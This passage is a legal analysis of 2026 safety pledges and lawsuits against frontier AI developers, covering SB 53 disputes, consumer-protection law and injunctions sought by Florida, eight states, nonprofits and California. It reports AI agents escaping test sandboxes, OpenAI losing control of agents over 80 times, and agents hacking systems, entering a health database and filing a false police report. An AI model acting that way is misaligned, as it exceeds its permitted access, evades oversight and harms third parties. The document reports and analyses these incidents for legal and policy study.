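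The Future of Life Institute uses a panel of outside experts to grade companies on safety more broadly. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got a D or lower. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that is at least as capable as people. The low grades for planning look reasonable after the accidents of 2026, though readers may suspect the institute of marking harshly because it campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Readers can't tell from a company's overall grade whether it reviewed a particular update properly.

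### Gemini 2.5 Pro: safety information after the release

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Critics said Google had broken its 2023 promise to report on significant new models. Google replied that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model internally, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available.

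In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaching the Seoul pledge. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter. Google said it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

Google's distinction between experimental and general release is less convincing because the public, not just a small group, used the experimental version for weeks without the safety information. The 2023 pledge made no exception for experimental models, but it set no deadline for the report, so Google could argue that it was merely slow.

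California's SB 53 now sets that deadline at deployment. A company might still try Google's argument, because the law doesn't count access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model as deployment, but that exception would be hard to apply to a model offered to everybody.

### OpenAI and the claims under SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High in cybersecurity as a precaution. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misbehaviour by a model with that rating before staff use it on a large scale, and the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put them in place. If so, OpenAI broke its own policy, which SB 53 makes unlawful.

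OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had intended to require these safeguards only when a model combined strong hacking skills with the ability to work alone for long periods, and that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. It also said it was confident it complied with the law. The Midas Project's reading fits the framework's text better, but a court might hesitate to fine a company over a sentence with two plausible meanings. The attorney general, who alone can seek the fine, does not appear to have acted on the complaint.

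In September, the Midas Project made further allegations, these concerning the separate Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), a Romanian report that draws on Fortune. Under the framework, OpenAI is supposed to assign each new model a risk level from one to three in four areas, including loss of control. The Midas Project found no such levels in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

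OpenAI disputes this interpretation too. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, and it says the newer document explains how those practices meet legal requirements. That answer works reasonably well for hacking, where both documents describe similar levels. It is weaker for loss of control because, as the Midas Project points out, the Preparedness Framework has no separate rating for it. OpenAI might have assigned the levels without publishing them, and then the dispute would be about disclosure. An official could settle that point quickly by asking OpenAI for the ratings.

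### How a promise can become binding

Even without a statute like SB 53, courts can hold companies to what they have told customers, investors or the other party to a contract.

Consumer-protection law forbids businesses from misleading customers about things that matter to their decisions. The Federal Trade Commission enforces a national version, and the states have their own. A false statement about current practice, such as a claim to monitor every test, is the easiest to challenge. A promise about the future is harder to challenge because a company may honestly change its mind. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was dropping its pause commitment, so a claim that it deceived anyone by continuing development afterwards would be weak.

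An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The commission may close the inquiry without bringing a case.

Anthropic's shares began trading in November, and securities law lets shareholders who lose money sue if the company's registration statement contained an important falsehood. They don't need to prove that Anthropic meant to deceive them. But a frank warning is a good defence. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* recounts that Anthropic warned in the filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe, so an investor could hardly claim that the company had hidden the danger. The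 usual remedy is also money for shareholders, which does little for anyone else the model harms.

A public pledge is rarely a contract, because the people who read it have given the company nothing in return. A bank that buys access to a model could negotiate for notice of every update and the right to refuse any of them. An outsider such as Hugging Face normally could not enforce the bank's contract.

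Elon Musk tried a related argument against OpenAI. He alleged that its founders' promises had created a charitable trust, which would oblige it to keep serving its original mission. He had given the organisation tens of millions of dollars, so his claim was much more specific than a member of the public's would be. In March 2025, federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers still refused to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company while the case continued. She called the existence of a trust a "toss-up", according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big*.

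### What a judge needs before stopping anything

A court can order someone to stop doing something by issuing an injunction. A preliminary or temporary injunction applies while a case is pending, before anyone has proved the allegations at trial. Gonzalez Rogers explained that federal courts rarely grant one. The person asking must show that they will probably win and that they face irreparable harm in the meantime. The judge also considers fairness to both sides and the public interest.

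State courts, where all the suits described below are pending, use their own versions of this test, and the same difficulty is likely to arise in each. The companies' warnings make it easy to argue that the possible harm is enormous, but they don't establish that a particular model will cause it soon. A judge must also weigh what would be lost by stopping work that many people value, and the burden of proof usually falls on whoever wants the work to stop.

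### Florida: no new models without outside approval

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, after prosecutors reviewed conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of a fatal shooting at Florida State University. Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible for the shooting.

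On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), the injunction would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval. It would also bar the company from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and from encouraging users to prolong conversations. Development could therefore continue with outside approval, but the accounts of the motion don't identify who would give it or what standard they would apply.

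The motion relies heavily on statements by OpenAI's leaders. Days earlier, Altman had told the UN Security Council that OpenAI should not train models without an extremely strong case that people could keep control of them. Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, had said he saw "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. Uthmeier called this a rare case in which "the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed" the injunction, as Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026) reported.

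These statements are good evidence that OpenAI takes the danger seriously, but they don't amount to consent. OpenAI replied that it wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

Florida argues that its consumer law requires the attorney general to show only a "clear legal right" to an order, based on likely success in the case, which would give the state a procedural advantage. But Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* notes that the law makes such an injunction "effective throughout the state". A Florida judge might be able to keep a new model from customers in Florida, but would have much more trouble stopping OpenAI from training it in another state.

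The alleged wrongs are also only loosely connected to the order. Florida accuses OpenAI of deception, negligence, defective design, failure to warn and creating a public nuisance, mostly over a product that people already use. An order about future training would have to rest largely on the security incidents, which the motion adds to the case.

OpenAI's arguments in separate suits by private plaintiffs over the shooting show how it might defend itself on other points. It argues that ChatGPT isn't a product and that chatbots aren't liable when criminals misuse factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If courts accept this, it would weaken Florida's claim of defective design, but the state's deception claim could survive. In one of the private suits, a victim's widow is also contesting OpenAI's First Amendment free-speech defense (Capriel,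 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

OpenAI tried to move Florida's case to federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back to state court in September. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models when Florida filed its motion, which made an order look less urgent, but the pause lasted only 11 days. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

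### Eight states: a ban on self-improving models

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. They allege that ChatGPT is designed to win users' trust and then reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps people plan violence. They argue that OpenAI broke consumer-protection laws by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety, and created a public nuisance by endangering residents' health.

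Eight US states suing OpenAI are seeking penalties, changes to ChatGPT, and a court order barring the company from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). There is no accepted way to prove that a highly capable model is aligned, so the order would in effect ban part of OpenAI's research indefinitely.

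Judges normally fit an order to the wrong that was proved. If Iowa proves that ChatGPT encouraged a teenager to harm himself, that would support an order to change how ChatGPT talks to teenagers, but not an order about automated AI research. The states also cite AI security incidents, which are more relevant to their demand about self-improving models, but that demand could fail even if they win everything else.

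Filing separately gives the states eight chances to obtain the order. If each suit had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 57%. The real chance would be lower because the suits are similar, and an argument that fails in Kansas may well fail in Nebraska. Two courts could also define "aligned" differently and leave OpenAI with conflicting orders.

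OpenAI says it has introduced protections for young users and will keep improving them. Mid-October reports described the claims against the company as unproven, and Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) noted that no court had established them.

### The nonprofits: a freeze at five companies

The broadest suit began in San Francisco on 12 November 2026, when the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models, according to Associated Press' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* (2026). HeadTopics' summary of that coverage, *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*, describes the requested halt as long enough for safety measures to catch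 up.

OpenAI's complaint about being singled out doesn't apply to this suit, which would stop five leading American developers together but leave Chinese ones free to continue. Four of the five companies have their headquarters in California, so the court has more power over their work than a Florida judge would.

The nonprofits sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. They allege that the companies' practices create a public nuisance by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of their computer systems. They cite incidents in which AI agents allegedly tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, entered an Australian government health database, sent a false report to Philadelphia police and got round a paywall protecting Georgia's vote count data.

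They also quote the companies' leaders. Dario Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Elon Musk has spoken of "civilization destruction". These statements help show that the companies knew of the danger. But a chief executive's guess about the long-term future is poor evidence of what the next model will do, and the incidents in the complaint caused far less harm than the outcomes these leaders describe.

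The nonprofits must first show that they have the right to sue. This law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property because of the practice, so fear of extinction isn't enough. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The nonprofits' position is harder because they ordinarily campaign about technology, and the companies can argue that the nonprofits would have spent the money anyway.

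If the case gets past that point, the judge may still decline to decide it. California courts can refuse an injunction under this law when it would involve them in complicated economic policy that belongs to legislators or a regulator. A freeze on the country's leading AI developers would be a very clear example. The nonprofits can reply that Congress has set no rules and that a court need not wait while people are in danger. A judge who agreed would still have to decide which models count as new, whether a safety update to an old one may go ahead, and what evidence would end the freeze.

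Meta declined to comment when the nonprofits filed the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. No ruling had emerged by mid-November.

### California: safer testing

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI four days later. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. This is the strongest kind of consumer-protection claim because it compares what the company said about its current practice with what it was allegedly doing. Bonta also alleges that unsafe testing is a public nuisance.

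The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's nuisance statute but not SB 53. The older laws suit the case better because SB 53 has no provision for ordering a company to change how it tests models.

Bonta's office reported that OpenAI had acknowledged losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The court might count violations differently, and Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

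The injunction would matter more than the fine. It would require OpenAI to monitor its models and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that OpenAI says it has already strengthened its safeguards and that every major laboratory faces the same problem. If the safeguards are as good as OpenAI says, an order to keep them would add little burden.

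| Suit | Order sought on development | Main obstacle | Status in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida v. OpenAI and Altman | No new models without independent safeguards and approval | A state order may not reach training elsewhere | Motion pending |
| Eight states v. OpenAI | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned | The alleged harms mostly concern ChatGPT's conversations | Filed; allegations unproven |
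| Nonprofits v. five companies | No development or deployment of new models | Right to sue; a judge may leave the question to legislators | Filed; no ruling |
| California v. OpenAI | Secure testing and monitoring, with no general freeze | Proving deception or a public nuisance | Filed; no ruling |

California's demand is the most modest of the four and probably the easiest for a judge to grant, because the court would not have to decide how likely AI is to destroy civilisation. It can check whether a sandbox has internet access or whether anyone responds to its alarms, and it can hear evidence about a break-in that has already happened.
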